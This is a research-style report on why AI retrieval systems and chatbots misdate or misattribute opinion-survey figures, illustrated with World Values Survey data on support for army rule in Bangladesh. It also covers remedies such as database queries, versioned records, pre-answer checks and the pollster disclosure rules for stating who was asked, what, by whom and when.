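Both models are small. The figures of 30% and 37% are based on about 50 questions each and have a margin of error of around 13 points, so the difference between them means little. In the other subjects, the document without an instruction flipped 15 to 17% of Llama's correct answers and 29 to 44% of Qwen's. A simple label also had a large effect on Qwen. This is a problem for survey figures because websites often leave the heading "latest results" on a page for years.

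The instruction is also realistic. Developers commonly tell a model to rely on the retrieved text because its memory is unreliable. Ahmed and colleagues' results show that a model that follows documents more closely also follows the old ones. Greater knowledge did not prevent this. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly on its own, yet one outdated document, apparently combined with the instruction, flipped 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. A smaller share flipped in law, 12 of 46.

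When given the current document instead, the models followed it in 97 to 100% of the cases they had previously got wrong. They could use retrieved text but were poor at identifying whether it still applied.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether dates help with this. For 50 of the changes, they showed a model the same old document twice, first with a prompt that gave a current date on which the recommendation was still valid, then with one that gave a date after it had changed. A model that took the dates into account would switch from the old answer to the new one. Qwen2.5-72B switched in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the researchers added a sentence stating when the recommendation had stopped applying, they switched in 50 and 47 cases. Smaller models improved much less.

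Recognising that a document was outdated did not prevent wrong answers. In a separate prompt, Llama-3.1-8B classified the old recommendation as superseded for all 87 medical questions. Yet when told to follow the text, it gave a wrong or unclear answer to 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without a document. It also misclassified 39 of the 87 current recommendations as superseded.

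Unlike a withdrawn medical recommendation, which is wrong, the 1996 survey of Bangladesh misleads only when an answer presents it as current or attaches it to another year. Survey figures also have no official expiry date. The nearest equivalent of Ahmed and colleagues' extra sentence would be a note beside the 1996 figure saying that researchers asked the same question again in 2002 and 2018. This experiment did not test such a note, but its results imply that "August 1996" alone may not stop a model from reporting the figure in the present tense.

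### Sorting documents by date

Developers can also try to keep old documents from reaching the model. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results before the model receives them. Each question had one current and two outdated documents. The re-ranker took the four best matches from the whole collection and scored each by adding half its similarity to the question, half its recency, and 0.1 if the text contained words indicating that it replaced an earlier rule. Recency ran from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest.

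With accurate dates, the share of answers that went wrong fell by 4.6 to 10.0 points. Three of the four reductions were statistically significant.

| Wrong answers after retrieval | Ordinary search | With re-ranker, dates accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

The improvement is useful, but more than half of the answers are still wrong. The re-ranker made almost no difference without dates. When the dates were incorrect, it never selected the current document and so did worse than a search that ignored dates.

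Publication dates would be the wrong dates for scoring the recency of many survey pages. Suppose a collection contains documents from 1981 to 2026. If the software dates the Bangladeshi surveys by their interviews, the recency scores for 2018 and 1996 differ by 22/45, or 0.49. If it uses the dates of the IHSN records, they differ by 2/45, or 0.04, and a page about the 1996 survey would rank first if it matched the user's wording only slightly better.

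Other common remedies have the same weakness. *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on retrieval errors, traces some outdated answers to questions that don't mention a time. One system it describes adds search terms that restrict the results to recent sources, such as those from the past two weeks. This makes sense for news, but for opinion surveys it would mostly find new articles about old interviews.

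### Dates that the software adds itself

Retrieval programs often record the date they fetched a page. This collection date doesn't show how old the contents are, since a program can fetch a page from 1996 today. Oh and colleagues tested whether the collection date still affects AI answers.

The researchers gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with the date editors had saved it, and asked a question whose answer differed between them. One question was which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. The August 2024 version named the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the July 2025 version named the Boston Bruins. Each version also had a collection date. In one condition, this was 16 July, the day in the question, for the newer version and 17 July for the older one. In the other, the researchers swapped the collection dates. The rest of the prompt, including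 the save dates, stayed the same, so the correct answer was the Bruins both times.

On 595 pages, the swap reduced accuracy by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points in five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%, and Microsoft's Phi-4 from 51.0% to 3.7%. Answers from the older version became more frequent by nearly the same amount, so the models had switched to that version based on the collection date instead of the date that mattered.

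Oh and colleagues then looked for ways to get rid of the effect:

- Telling the models not to choose by collection date left losses of 37.9 to 50.8 points on a separate set of 128 pages.
- Explaining that both texts were archived versions of the same page left losses of 42.2 to 57.8 points.
- With invented companies and people, which the models could not remember from training, the losses rose to between 92.2 and 95.7 points.
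- Letting Qwen3.5-35B reason before answering reduced its loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points.

The swap hardly affected the two most advanced models in the study, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. On the Wikipedia pages, it changed their accuracy by at most 2.3 points, too little to distinguish from no effect. On the invented records, both answered everything correctly at their higher reasoning setting. Claude lost 14.1 points at the lower setting, mainly because its longer answers failed the strict comparison with the expected wording, but 99.6% of its replies still contained the right answer. Reasoning cannot be switched off completely in either model, so the study cannot show whether reasoning or something else about them explains why the swap had so little effect.

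Oh and colleagues chose the dates to provoke a conflict, so these losses don't show how often real chatbots make this error. Swapping the collection dates lowered scores by at most 6.2 points when both dates were months after the day in the question. But one of their conditions could easily arise with surveys. They imagined that the software fetches an old version of a page on the day of the question, having saved a newer version the day before. The five open-weight models lost 29.0 to 39.6 points in this condition. A model would face the same conflict if a user asked about today and it had a cached page about the 2018 survey and a freshly fetched page about the 2002 survey.

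Even a true collection date, identical for both versions, reduced accuracy by 3.5 to 15.2 points compared with leaving it out, though the difference was statistically significant in only three of the five models. Designers who use smaller models therefore have a reason to remove collection dates from the text they give the models. For questions about the earlier date, choosing the right version before the model writes its answer raised accuracy by 15.0 to 30.9 points over giving the model both versions. The same step would suit a question about what Bangladeshis thought in 1996.

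### How often deployed chatbots get dates and sources wrong

Several organisations have audited the chatbots that people actually use. They asked about news, voting rules and economic data, so the error rates they found are at best a rough guide to how often chatbots misreport opinion surveys.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. Journalists rated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and separation of opinion from fact. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 45% had at least one significant problem, 31% had problems with sources and 20% had major errors of fact, a category that includes outdated information. The 31% includes other sourcing problems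 as well as misattribution. According to the EBU, Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, which took part in the study, gives examples of outdated facts in its *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Chatbots named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office, and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had succeeded him. Anyone who follows the news can easily spot such errors, but nothing comparable would alert them to a survey percentage from the wrong year.

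ASIS International notes that the share of answers with significant problems, on questions based on BBC reporting, fell from 51% in a BBC study of February 2025 to 37% in the audit. In February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports in six regional services. The best systems chose the right answer more than 90% of the time, but picking the correct option is easier than writing an answer with the right date and source.

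The same researchers report in a summary for Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute, that accuracy dropped sharply when a question contained a slightly false assumption. Users can easily make such mistakes about surveys. Someone who has seen the years 2021 and 2023 on two catalogue pages might ask why support for army rule in Bangladesh rose between those years. A chatbot that accepts the assumption could attach real percentages to years when the WVS interviewed nobody there.

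The Tow Center gave eight AI search tools 200 articles from 20 publishers and asked them to identify each article and credit its source, according to The Next Web. More than 60% of the 1,600 replies were wrong. ChatGPT's search tool, the only one that answered every time, was completely right about 28% of the articles and completely wrong about 57%. This task is harder than ordinary citation, in which the chatbot has just retrieved the page it cites. It is closer to what a chatbot must do when a news story gives a percentage without naming the pollster.

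In a larger and more recent audit, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok 3,136 questions about politics, foreign affairs, the economy and other subjects. It counted an answer as inaccurate if it contained at least one verifiable error, such as a wrong date, number or attribution. By that measure, 9% of ChatGPT's answers were inaccurate, compared with 25% of Gemini's, 41% of Claude's and 43% of Grok's. The widely reported figure of 90% for election questions is much broader because it also includes political bias and poor choice of sources.

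AI judges did the grading, after Forum AI had adjusted them until they agreed with a panel of experts in 86% of cases. That rate is respectable, but the judges still disagreed with the experts in about one case in seven, so differences of a few points between chatbots would mean little. All four developers had a chance to respond, but only Anthropic commented. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg, in an article reprinted by The Star, that the company would welcome a look at the underlying data and that it trains Claude to be politically even-handed.

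Claude had the best average score for source quality but still made factual errors in four out of ten answers. In one, it attributed two quotations to Representative Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier, although the radio network NPR had credited them to Adelita Grijalva. An answer can therefore cite a good source and still attach the wrong name or number to it.

AI answers about voting have similar problems. Before the 2026 midterm elections, the American organisation States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI on common voter questions. The organisation's *AI and Elections* reports that the answers were incomplete and inconsistent, although their accuracy was improving.

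Forum AI comes closest to covering opinion surveys, because public opinion was among its topics. It found errors in about one in three answers, but that figure is for a group of topics that also includes election procedures, Iran, the economy and AI. It does describe one question about a group's opinions, which was how American liberals view gun regulation. Claude and Grok both cited Ammo.com, an online ammunition and firearms retailer whose blog is called the "Resistance Library". Better answers relied on pollsters such as Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac. The retailer may well quote a pollster's percentage correctly, but a business with an interest in the issue has then chosen which survey, question and year the user hears about.

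## Retrieving figures from survey records and checking them before answering

A builder can have the system search a database of surveys instead of the open web, so that websites such as Ammo.com don't determine which survey it uses. The builder can then keep the date, population and question attached to every number, mark data that a newer version has replaced, and have a program check the finished sentence against the survey record before the user sees it.

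### Letting a database supply the number

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has developed this approach for economic statistics. In *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) began by testing general chatbots on the seemingly simple task of making a table of annual growth rates from 2018 to 2025 for the seven large economies of the G7. The prompt told the chatbot to use data from the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. The blog Conversable Economist gives the results for ChatGPT.

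| Set-up | Prompts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| A new conversation for each prompt | 10 | 17% |
| One conversation, with the report uploaded | 5 | 14% |

These percentages presumably refer to individual growth rates, of which a complete table has 56. They can't refer to whole tables, because 34% of ten tables would be 3.4 tables. ChatGPT could reuse its earlier tables, so the ten replies in one conversation were not separate tests. The 17% is therefore a better guide to what someone asking for the first time would get.

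Uploading the right source did not help. Five replies are too few to show that it made things worse, but they are a reason not to assume that a model will copy correctly from a long document. *Instilling Trust through Statistics* (Kroese, 2025), by the IMF's chief statistician, describes what is evidently the same test. It dates from December 2025, so the chatbots tested are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

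Kroese adds that most of the wrong numbers were close to the right ones, which makes them harder to detect. Tebrake (2025), in *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, gives an example in which the chatbot's debt figure was 117.1. That was plausible as either gross or net debt, but the *World Economic Outlook* listed gross debt as 123.256 and net debt as 97.594.

StatGPT, the IMF's alternative, uses the language model only to turn a user's plain-language request into a structured query. Software then runs the query on a statistical agency's database through its API, an interface for programs, and the database returns the figure. Tebrake, who calls this the system's "big idea", argues that it rules out invented numbers because the developers control the query and the model never generates the digits.

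According to the IMF, users get the exact published figure "every time". That is believable if it means that figures are copied accurately, but the model can still query the database for the wrong data. In Data Stewards' *StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data*, Stefaan Verhulst and Adam Zable point out that poor descriptions of the data can lead even a well-designed system to the wrong series, unit or period. For example, a user who asks about "inflation" may get whichever price index was easiest to find.

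For the Bangladeshi example, the query would specify the country, the army-rule question and all available years. The database would return the distributions for 1996, 2002 and 2018, and anyone who doubted the answer could read the query to see what the system had looked for.

### Which survey databases an AI system can use

Some pollsters now let AI systems query their data directly. Most do so through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic that lets an AI assistant search an outside data source during a conversation.

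Morning Consult, an American polling company, offers an MCP connector for Claude and ChatGPT that lets the assistant list the available surveys with their countries and date ranges, search the questions by keyword, and run its own database queries. The company advertises "hallucination-free data", but this can apply only to the figures, since the assistant still chooses the survey question and writes the sentence reporting the result. Some of its sample prompts ask for sample sizes, so builders can't assume the assistant will include them unasked.

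The British pollster YouGov followed in the summer of 2026, according to Daily Research News' *YouGov Adds Support for MCP AI Data Access* (2026), published on 30 June. YouGov offers the service to its data-integration clients for audience profiles and custom research. It covers 49 markets, and YouGov suggests using it for media plans, campaign briefs and brand reports. Neither company's connector is aimed mainly at moral or political questions, although a client could commission a survey on such a question.

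Google's Data Commons, which brings together public statistics, is open to a wider group of developers. Moscoe (2026), in *Access public data insights faster*, reports that Data Commons introduced an MCP server in September 2025. Google has hosted the server since February 2026, so developers no longer have to run it on their own machines. They would still have to check whether Data Commons contains a particular opinion survey.

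Academic archives are a more natural place to look for the army-rule question, but using them takes more work. IHSN lets anyone export its description of a WVS survey in DDI/XML or JSON, which are both machine-readable. A builder could fill a small database from these files. The Roper Center at Cornell University holds one of the world's leading collections of opinion surveys, searchable through an interface called iPOLL, according to MDL Data's *Roper Center iPOLL*.

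Even a page designed for programs can leave the interview dates out of its date field. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, provides a plain-text version of Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson (2026), *Methodology*, with labelled fields at the top. The "date" field contains 17 June 2026, the day Pew published the page. The interview dates, 17–23 February, are in the prose of the description field. Software that reads only the date field would date the interviews almost four months too late.

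### When several surveys answer the same question

One agency is usually responsible for an official growth rate. Even so, Tebrake's slides show 20 possible sources and 11 possible indicators for a request about growth and inflation in the G7. Choosing a figure for public opinion is harder, because any number of pollsters can ask people in a country the same question, and none of their results is official.

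In 2018 two organisations asked Bangladeshis whether their country was heading in the right direction. The International Republican Institute (IRI) found in May that 62% thought so, while the Asia Foundation's *Bangladesh's Democracy 2018* reports more than two-thirds. Both figures can be right. IRI found 75% in April 2017 and 76% in September 2019, so opinion may have changed between the two 2018 surveys. Differences in sampling or question wording could also explain the gap.

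A database with one number per country and year could hold only one of these results. A survey database needs a separate entry for each survey, and an answer has to name the survey it uses or give both results. IMF-style retrieval solves the copying problem for opinion data but does not determine which survey to use.

Wording can also change within a single pollster's series. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since at least 2022 how much they have heard or read about AI. A footnote mentions that before 2026 the question began by explaining that AI is designed to learn tasks that people typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. If a program copies the percentages without the footnote, a model may present a difference between 2023 and 2026 as a change in the public when part of it comes from the new wording.

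The OECD describes the same loss in official statistics, where the reference period or a note about a revision can disappear between the statistical office and an AI answer. It also cites a study by Yun and colleagues in which retrieval accuracy was 90.7% on well-structured policy text and 85.6% on a less structured collection. Better-structured sources apparently help, though the two collections may have differed in other ways.

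### The record for the Bangladeshi figure

To keep this information together, the builder can store each result as a record with separate fields. The record for the 39% who favoured army rule in 2018 would look roughly like this.

| Field | Entry | Mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People in Bangladesh aged 18 or over | Applying the figure to another group |
| Survey | World Values Survey, wave 7 | Crediting the archive or a newspaper |
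| Fieldwork date | 2018, months missing | Using a publication or catalogue date |
| Question | "Having the army rule" as a way of governing the country | Using confidence in the armed forces |
| Shares, from very good to very bad | 13.1%, 25.9%, 22.2%, 38.9% | Changing a number or reversing the scale |
| Base | Those who chose an option, weighted | Describing the share as one of all adults |
| Sample size | 1,200 | Using the size of another survey |
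| Calculation | Saha and colleagues | Treating it as the archive's own table |
| Data file | Version 5.0 in IHSN's catalogue | Using a file that the WVS has since corrected |
| Other surveys with this question | 1996 and 2002 | Missing a change of opinion |

The date needs the most care, because 2018 also appears in the records of the two earlier surveys. IHSN names the 1996 data file "WV3_Data_Bangladesh_1996_Spss_v20180912", and the 2002 file name has the same ending, which looks like a version date of 12 September 2018. A search for "Bangladesh 2018 army rule" could return either of these older files. If the system used one, it would report support of 6.8% (1996) or 19.0% (2002) instead of 39.0%.

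The wave label can't replace a missing fieldwork date. IHSN dates the third wave of the WVS to 1995–1998, while *Bangladesh World Values Survey*, an entry in the GHDx catalogue of health data, dates it to 1994–1999. The GHDx entry also gives the period covered as January to December 1996, although all the interviews took place in August. A builder who finds only a year should store the year and leave the months empty.

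Datasets can also number the same scale in opposite directions. In the WVS file for Bangladesh, 1 stands for "very good" and 4 for "very bad". QoG's *Political system* shows the reverse order for a combined dataset from the Quality of Government Institute that includes the WVS. A program that counted 1 and 2 as support in both datasets would wrongly report that 61.1% of Bangladeshis with an opinion favoured army rule in 2018. The record should therefore store the wording of each answer option along with its number.

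Two correct percentages may not be comparable if they are shares of different groups. GAMAAN's *Military rule* reports a survey that asked Iranians almost the same question. In it, 6% answered "very good" and 10.1% "fairly good", but these are shares of all respondents, including the 7.9% with no opinion. Leaving that group out, as the Bangladeshi figures do, raises the favourable share from 16.1% to 17.5%. The difference is small because few people had no opinion.

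GAMAAN also gives two sample sizes, 16,850 people and an "effective" 1,498. The second is roughly the size of a simple random sample that would be equally precise. Anyone who saw only the larger number would greatly overestimate the survey's precision.

A builder should also calculate the percentages from the data file instead of copying a table of counts. IHSN warns, next to the results for a neighbouring question about the army, that its counts describe the cases in the file and are not summary statistics for the population. The unweighted counts for 1996 happened to give the published shares, but those from other surveys may not.

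### Replaced data and earlier surveys

When a database contains several versions of the same material, the system needs information about how they are related. The re-ranker in the previous section sorted documents by date, which uses only part of this information. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) presents a system that stores the relations between versions.

When preparing documents, VersionRAG groups the versions of each document, links them in order and records what changed from one to the next. It takes the changes from the publisher's list if there is one and otherwise compares the texts. When a question arrives, a language model classifies it as a request for a version's content, a list of versions or a change. VersionRAG can then search only the right version or follow the links to the change.

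Huwiler and colleagues tested it against ordinary retrieval and GraphRAG, which links the things mentioned in documents but doesn't track versions. They used 100 questions about 34 pieces of software documentation. One question asked how stable a certain function was in version 15.14.0 of the program Node.js. An ordinary search for the answer also returned passages about other versions.

| Correct answers with DeepSeek-R1 70B | Ordinary retrieval | GraphRAG | VersionRAG |
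|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 questions | 58% | 64% | 90% |
| Content (60 questions) | 77% | 70% | 93% |
| Lists of versions (20) | 35% | 80% | 100% |
| Changes (20) | 25% | 30% | 70% |

On the 20 content questions that named a version, VersionRAG was right every time and ordinary retrieval was right 55% of the time. But the advantage depended on the language model. With the small Llama 3 8B, VersionRAG was right only 55% of the time overall, against 47% for ordinary retrieval.

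The test is small, and the people who wrote the questions also built the winning system, so the 32-point lead may not hold elsewhere. The result for named versions is still convincing, because a model can't confuse two versions if it receives only one. Choosing the right version beforehand also raised accuracy in Oh and colleagues' experiment with Wikipedia pages.

A builder has to treat a corrected data file differently from a new survey. When the WVS corrects a data file, the new file replaces the old one, and the system should stop using figures from the old file. A new survey doesn't replace earlier ones, so the 1996 record should list the later surveys but have no mark that makes the record look withdrawn.

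Software that ranks material lower because it is old would miss survey figures that are old but still the latest available. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) proposes useful fields for the period in which a document is valid and for the document that replaces it. But by default, the system also halves a document's confidence score every 30 days unless people keep using it. An unused official document would fall below the threshold for normal searches within about three months, whereas the latest WVS figure for Bangladesh is eight years old.

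The model also has to receive the withdrawal mark, since it may not otherwise know about the withdrawal or mention it. The OECD cites a study by Thelwall and colleagues, who had ChatGPT assess 217 retracted research articles thirty times each. ChatGPT did not mention a retraction in any of its 6,510 replies.

### Checking the sentence before the user sees it

Even when the model has retrieved the correct record, it may change a number or add a year from memory, so the last step is to compare the draft with the record. Suppose the model writes, "In 2023, 39% of Bangladeshis supported army rule, according to IHSN."

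The percentage passes, because 13.1 and 25.9 add up to 39.0. The year fails, because the fieldwork took place in 2018 and IHSN created its catalogue entry in 2023. The source fails too, because the WVS conducted the survey. "Bangladeshis" is too broad for a figure that leaves out people without an opinion. The software can correct the year and source itself or return the draft to the model with a list of the errors.

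The program must compare the year in the draft with the record's fieldwork field alone. If it searched the whole record, it would accept "in 2018, 7% of Bangladeshis supported army rule", because the 1996 record has 2018 in its file name. The program should also check the percentage and the year together against the same survey. Otherwise, an answer about several surveys could combine the 39% from 2018 with the year 2002.

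A builder can go further and have the model write a sentence with gaps for the year, percentage and pollster, which software then fills from the record. This extends the IMF's idea from finding the number to writing the sentence.

Neither method helps if the system has chosen the wrong record. A draft that reads "in 2018, 90% of Bangladeshis supported the army" would match both the number and the year in the 2018 record on confidence in the armed forces. A person or a second model has to compare the user's question with the wording of the survey question. That comparison takes judgement, and a second model can make the same mistake as the first. The IMF's test covers economic figures and VersionRAG's covers software manuals, so it is unknown how many errors the whole check would catch in answers about public opinion.

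### Costs and missing surveys

Direct access often costs money. Morning Consult's connector works only with an active account and returns only the data in the customer's subscription, while YouGov's is for clients. The OECD worries that convenient access to official statistics could also move to paid AI services, even if the figures themselves stay free. A public chatbot can't rely on a licence that covers only one company's staff, so its builder may have to use open archives and accept older data.

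Academic surveys also have gaps. Daryani and colleagues looked for countries with at least three surveys in waves 4 to 7 of the World Values Survey (WVS), including one in the latest wave, and found 40. Only 14 of them took part in all four waves. In nine of the 40, at least one question needed for the study had too few answers in some wave.

Daryani and colleagues found that the missing answers were concentrated on politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies.

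For some questions, the system will find no survey. The answer should say so and name the databases searched, because a survey may exist elsewhere. It can offer a related result if it includes the question respondents were actually asked. For example, if someone asks whether Bangladeshis have wanted army rule since the government fell in 2024, the answer could give the 2018 result with its date.

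## Stating who was asked, what, by whom and when

The record for the 2018 survey of Bangladesh has ten fields, too many for one sentence. A builder has to decide which facts users need next to the percentage and which they can look up through a link. Pollsters have the same problem when newspapers and broadcasters report their results, and their professional associations have rules for it.

### What pollsters must disclose

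*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices*, which the American Association for Public Opinion Research amended in June 2026, lists the facts that members undertake to disclose when they release results, including the sponsor, the organisation that did the research, the exact wording of the questions, the population, the method of recruiting people, the mode (such as telephone or face-to-face interviews), the dates, the number of completed interviews and the weighting. Members also undertake to make a reasonable effort to let readers find these facts without following several links.

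ESOMAR and WAPOR, two international associations of opinion and market researchers, give a similar list in their *Guideline on Opinion Polls and Published Surveys* (2014). They let pollsters put details on a website when these are too long for a newspaper or broadcast, but even a radio report must include who conducted the survey, who sponsored it, when the interviews took place and by what method. The same minimum applies to an article that summarises several surveys, which is close to what a chatbot does. ESOMAR's list of key requirements adds the population and the sample size for any published report. The associations' agreement is weaker evidence of what readers need than it looks, because they borrow from one another. For example, WAPOR (2021) reviewed AAPOR's code before adopting its own new one.

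ESOMAR and WAPOR don't normally hold pollsters responsible for how other people report their results, though pollsters should be ready to correct mistakes they learn of. While pollsters can find errors in a newspaper, they never see a chatbot's private replies. The chatbot's builder therefore has to apply the rules, because nobody else can enforce them.

AAPOR's members agreed that words such as "poll" and "survey" imply human respondents and should not describe AI-generated data. A chatbot that estimates a group's opinion from its training therefore shouldn't introduce the estimate with "surveys show".

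### What goes in the sentence

A fact belongs in the sentence if users would misunderstand the percentage without it. For Bangladesh, the answer could be: "In 2018, 39% of Bangladeshi adults who gave an opinion told World Values Survey interviewers that army rule was a fairly or very good way to govern the country." This is a dated statement, meaning it gives the time it applies to. It also gives the population, the survey and the question, in under thirty words.

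| Fact | In the sentence | Behind the link |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Year, with months if opinion moves quickly | Exact days |
| Population | Country or group, and whether the figure leaves anyone out | Age limits, excluded districts |
| Question | Close paraphrase | Exact wording, answer options, preceding questions |
| Who did it | Name of the survey or pollster | Firm that did the interviews |
| Sponsor | If it has an interest in the result | Otherwise |
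| Mode and sample size | If they limit what the figure can show | Otherwise |
| "Don't know" | If the share is large or has changed a lot | Otherwise |
| Sampling and weighting | No | Yes |

A chatbot should state the survey question, even though ESOMAR and WAPOR's minimum for broadcasts doesn't include it. In IRI's *National Survey of Bangladesh* (2025), for example, 79% of respondents approved of the job the army was doing, which doesn't mean they supported army rule.

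An answer can usually leave the interview method to the linked source, since few users would understand "computer-assisted personal interviewing". The method matters more when it affected who took part. Gallup Pakistan's *A Study of Political Sentiments in Bangladesh* (2025) reports about 500 telephone interviews, and 69% of the respondents lived in towns, compared with 32% in IRI's sample. An answer that uses the telephone survey should mention that it reached mostly people in towns.

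Shortening a pollster's name can credit the wrong company. Gallup Pakistan has no connection with the American company Gallup and asks to be credited by its full name. The population also needs checking. In Gallup Pakistan's report, the summary describes respondents in Bangladesh, but the methodology slide gives the population as adults "across Pakistan". For the IRI survey, "a survey for IRI" is more accurate than "a survey by IRI", because a local research firm did the interviews.

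ESOMAR and WAPOR require pollsters to report the share of "don't know" answers when it could change how people interpret the result, and to mention any large change in that share when they compare surveys. In Bangladesh, the share fell from 17.6% in 1996 to 9.7% in 2002. When an AI compares those two years, it should therefore say that both percentages it reports leave out people without an opinion, and link to the two "don't know" shares.

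A link helps only if the page behind it contains the missing facts. *What policy positions are publicly acceptable in Bangladesh?* (Ahmed, Islam and Satter, 2026) reports that 68.5% of respondents supported a theocratic state. Its summary page gives no interview dates, sample size or mode, so a system that retrieves the figure there should open the attached policy brief before using it. The sentence should also include the date, population, question and pollster because links are lost when someone copies an answer into a message or hears it from a voice assistant.

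### Writing the date

The sentence should give the fieldwork date rather than the publication date. BIGD, a research institute in Dhaka, interviewed Bangladeshis by telephone in July 2025 and published the report in January 2026 (BIGD, 2026).

Pollsters sometimes give conflicting interview dates. IRI's 2025 report gives 13 September as the start date, but IRI's press release gives 1 September. Two versions of a report by the consulting firm Innovision differ even more about when the second round of its election survey took place. The earlier version (Innovision, 2025) dates it to July–September 2025, and the later version dates it to 2–15 September. When the builder can't settle such a conflict, the answer can use a less exact date that fits both versions, such as "in September and October 2025" for the IRI survey. Innovision's later version is presumably a correction, so "in September 2025"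 is reasonable for that survey.

Survey results belong in the past tense. "In 2018, 39% said" reports what people told interviewers, whereas "39% of Bangladeshis say" is a claim about today that the survey can't support. ESOMAR and WAPOR make the same point about pre-election polls, which they say reflect opinion at the time of the poll.

"Currently" has the same fault as the present tense, and "still" is worse, because it also implies that someone has checked that nothing changed. "Recent" is too vague, since it could mean last week for an election poll and eight years ago for the WVS. Prothom Alo's *Satisfaction with govt stands at 54pc, PM at 66pc* (2026) reports that Doppler Opinion Research "recently" telephoned people who had taken part in an earlier survey, and that the company released the results "on Wednesday afternoon". Readers could work out the dates the week it was published,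 but a chatbot that copied those words a year later would mislead its users. "Latest" is acceptable with a year and a named series, as in "the latest World Values Survey result, from 2018", provided the system checks for a newer one each time.

Wave labels are too imprecise for an answer about one country, and papers disagree on the years of WVS wave 7. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (2022) gives 2017 to 2020, while *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) gives 2018 to 2023. Each country takes part only once per wave, so the answer can give that country's fieldwork date. An answer that compares many countries can say "in interviews between 2017 and 2023, depending on the country" and list the years for each country in a table.

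Using wave labels as dates also distorts the pace of change. IHSN dates wave 4 to 1999–2004, but the Bangladeshi interviews took place in 2002. Support for army rule rose 20 points between the 2002 and 2018 surveys, or 1.2 points a year. Someone who instead used the first year of the wave 4 label and the last year of the usual wave 7 label, 1999 and 2022, would get 0.9 points a year.

### When a major event followed the interviews

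Bangladesh has had two changes of government since the WVS interviews of 2018. An interim government under Muhammad Yunus replaced Sheikh Hasina's, and the Bangladesh Nationalist Party formed a government after the election of 12 February 2026. An AI should tell a user who asks about army rule today that the 2018 figure predates both changes.

Opinion can move quickly after an event such as an uprising. In Prothom Alo's *সংস্কারের উদ্যোগে বাধা ‘ডিপ স্টেট’*, a Bengali-language article on BIGD's surveys, the share of respondents who thought Bangladesh was politically on the right track fell 29 points in about a year, from 71% after the 2024 uprising to 42% in July 2025. An answer that cites a 2024 survey from Bangladesh should therefore give the month, because the year alone is too imprecise.

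The answer can add one sentence: "The interviews took place six years before Sheikh Hasina's government fell in August 2024." It should not include a guess about how the event changed opinion. People who had just forced out a government might insist more strongly on elections, or they might trust the army with more power, given how many approved of its work in 2025. Naming an event also suggests that it mattered, so the answer should only mention one that is relevant to the question. A change of government is clearly relevant to a question about how to govern the country, but mentioning it next to a figure on happiness would be harder to justify.

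The answer should also say if the event happened during the interviews, and the builder needs exact dates to know whether it did. An event in August 2025 would fall during Innovision's fieldwork according to the first version of its report, but before the fieldwork according to the second.

The system should also look for a survey taken after the event. Several pollsters have interviewed Bangladeshis since August 2024.

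| Survey | Fieldwork | Mode | A political result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup Pakistan | 2–17 June 2025 | Telephone | 70% rated the government's performance as good |
| BIGD | July 2025 | Telephone | 42% thought the country was politically on the right track |
| IRI | 13 September–12 October 2025 | In person | 79% approved of the army's job |
| Doppler | 2026, "recently" in Prothom Alo | Telephone | 48.6% thought the country was going in the right direction |

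None of these results can replace the 39%, because none measures whether people think army rule is a good way to govern. IRI's is the closest in subject, and the answer could mention it separately, with its own question and date.

### How far an old figure could be out

Age can put a survey figure out by more than its margin of error. For 39% in a simple random sample of 1,200 people, the margin is about 2.8 percentage points. Between 1996 and 2018, support for army rule among Bangladeshis with an opinion rose much further than that:

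(39.0 − 6.8) ÷ 22 years ≈ 1.5 points a year

If support had kept rising at that pace, the 2018 figure would be about 12 points too low by 2026, more than four times the margin of error. The error from using an old figure would have exceeded the sampling error after two years.

Nobody knows whether support kept rising at the same pace. The 12 points only indicate how large the error could be, and a chatbot must not add them to the old figure and report that 51% now favour army rule. The pace varied even across the three existing surveys. Support rose by 2.0 points a year from 1996 to 2002 and by 1.2 points a year from 2002 to 2018. Over eight years, those rates would produce a rise of 16 or about 10 points.

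Opinion can also reverse. In IRI's surveys, the share of Bangladeshis who thought their country was heading in the right direction rose from 33% in November 2013 to 75% in April 2017. Extending that trend would have put the share at 100% by the middle of 2019, but it was 76% that September. It then fell to 44% in April 2023 and was 53% in the autumn of 2025. IRI says it updated its sampling frame in 2023, so part of the fall may come from the change in method. If none of it does, the share fell by an average of 9 points a year. At that rate, it would change by 1.4 points, the 2025 survey's margin of error, in two months.

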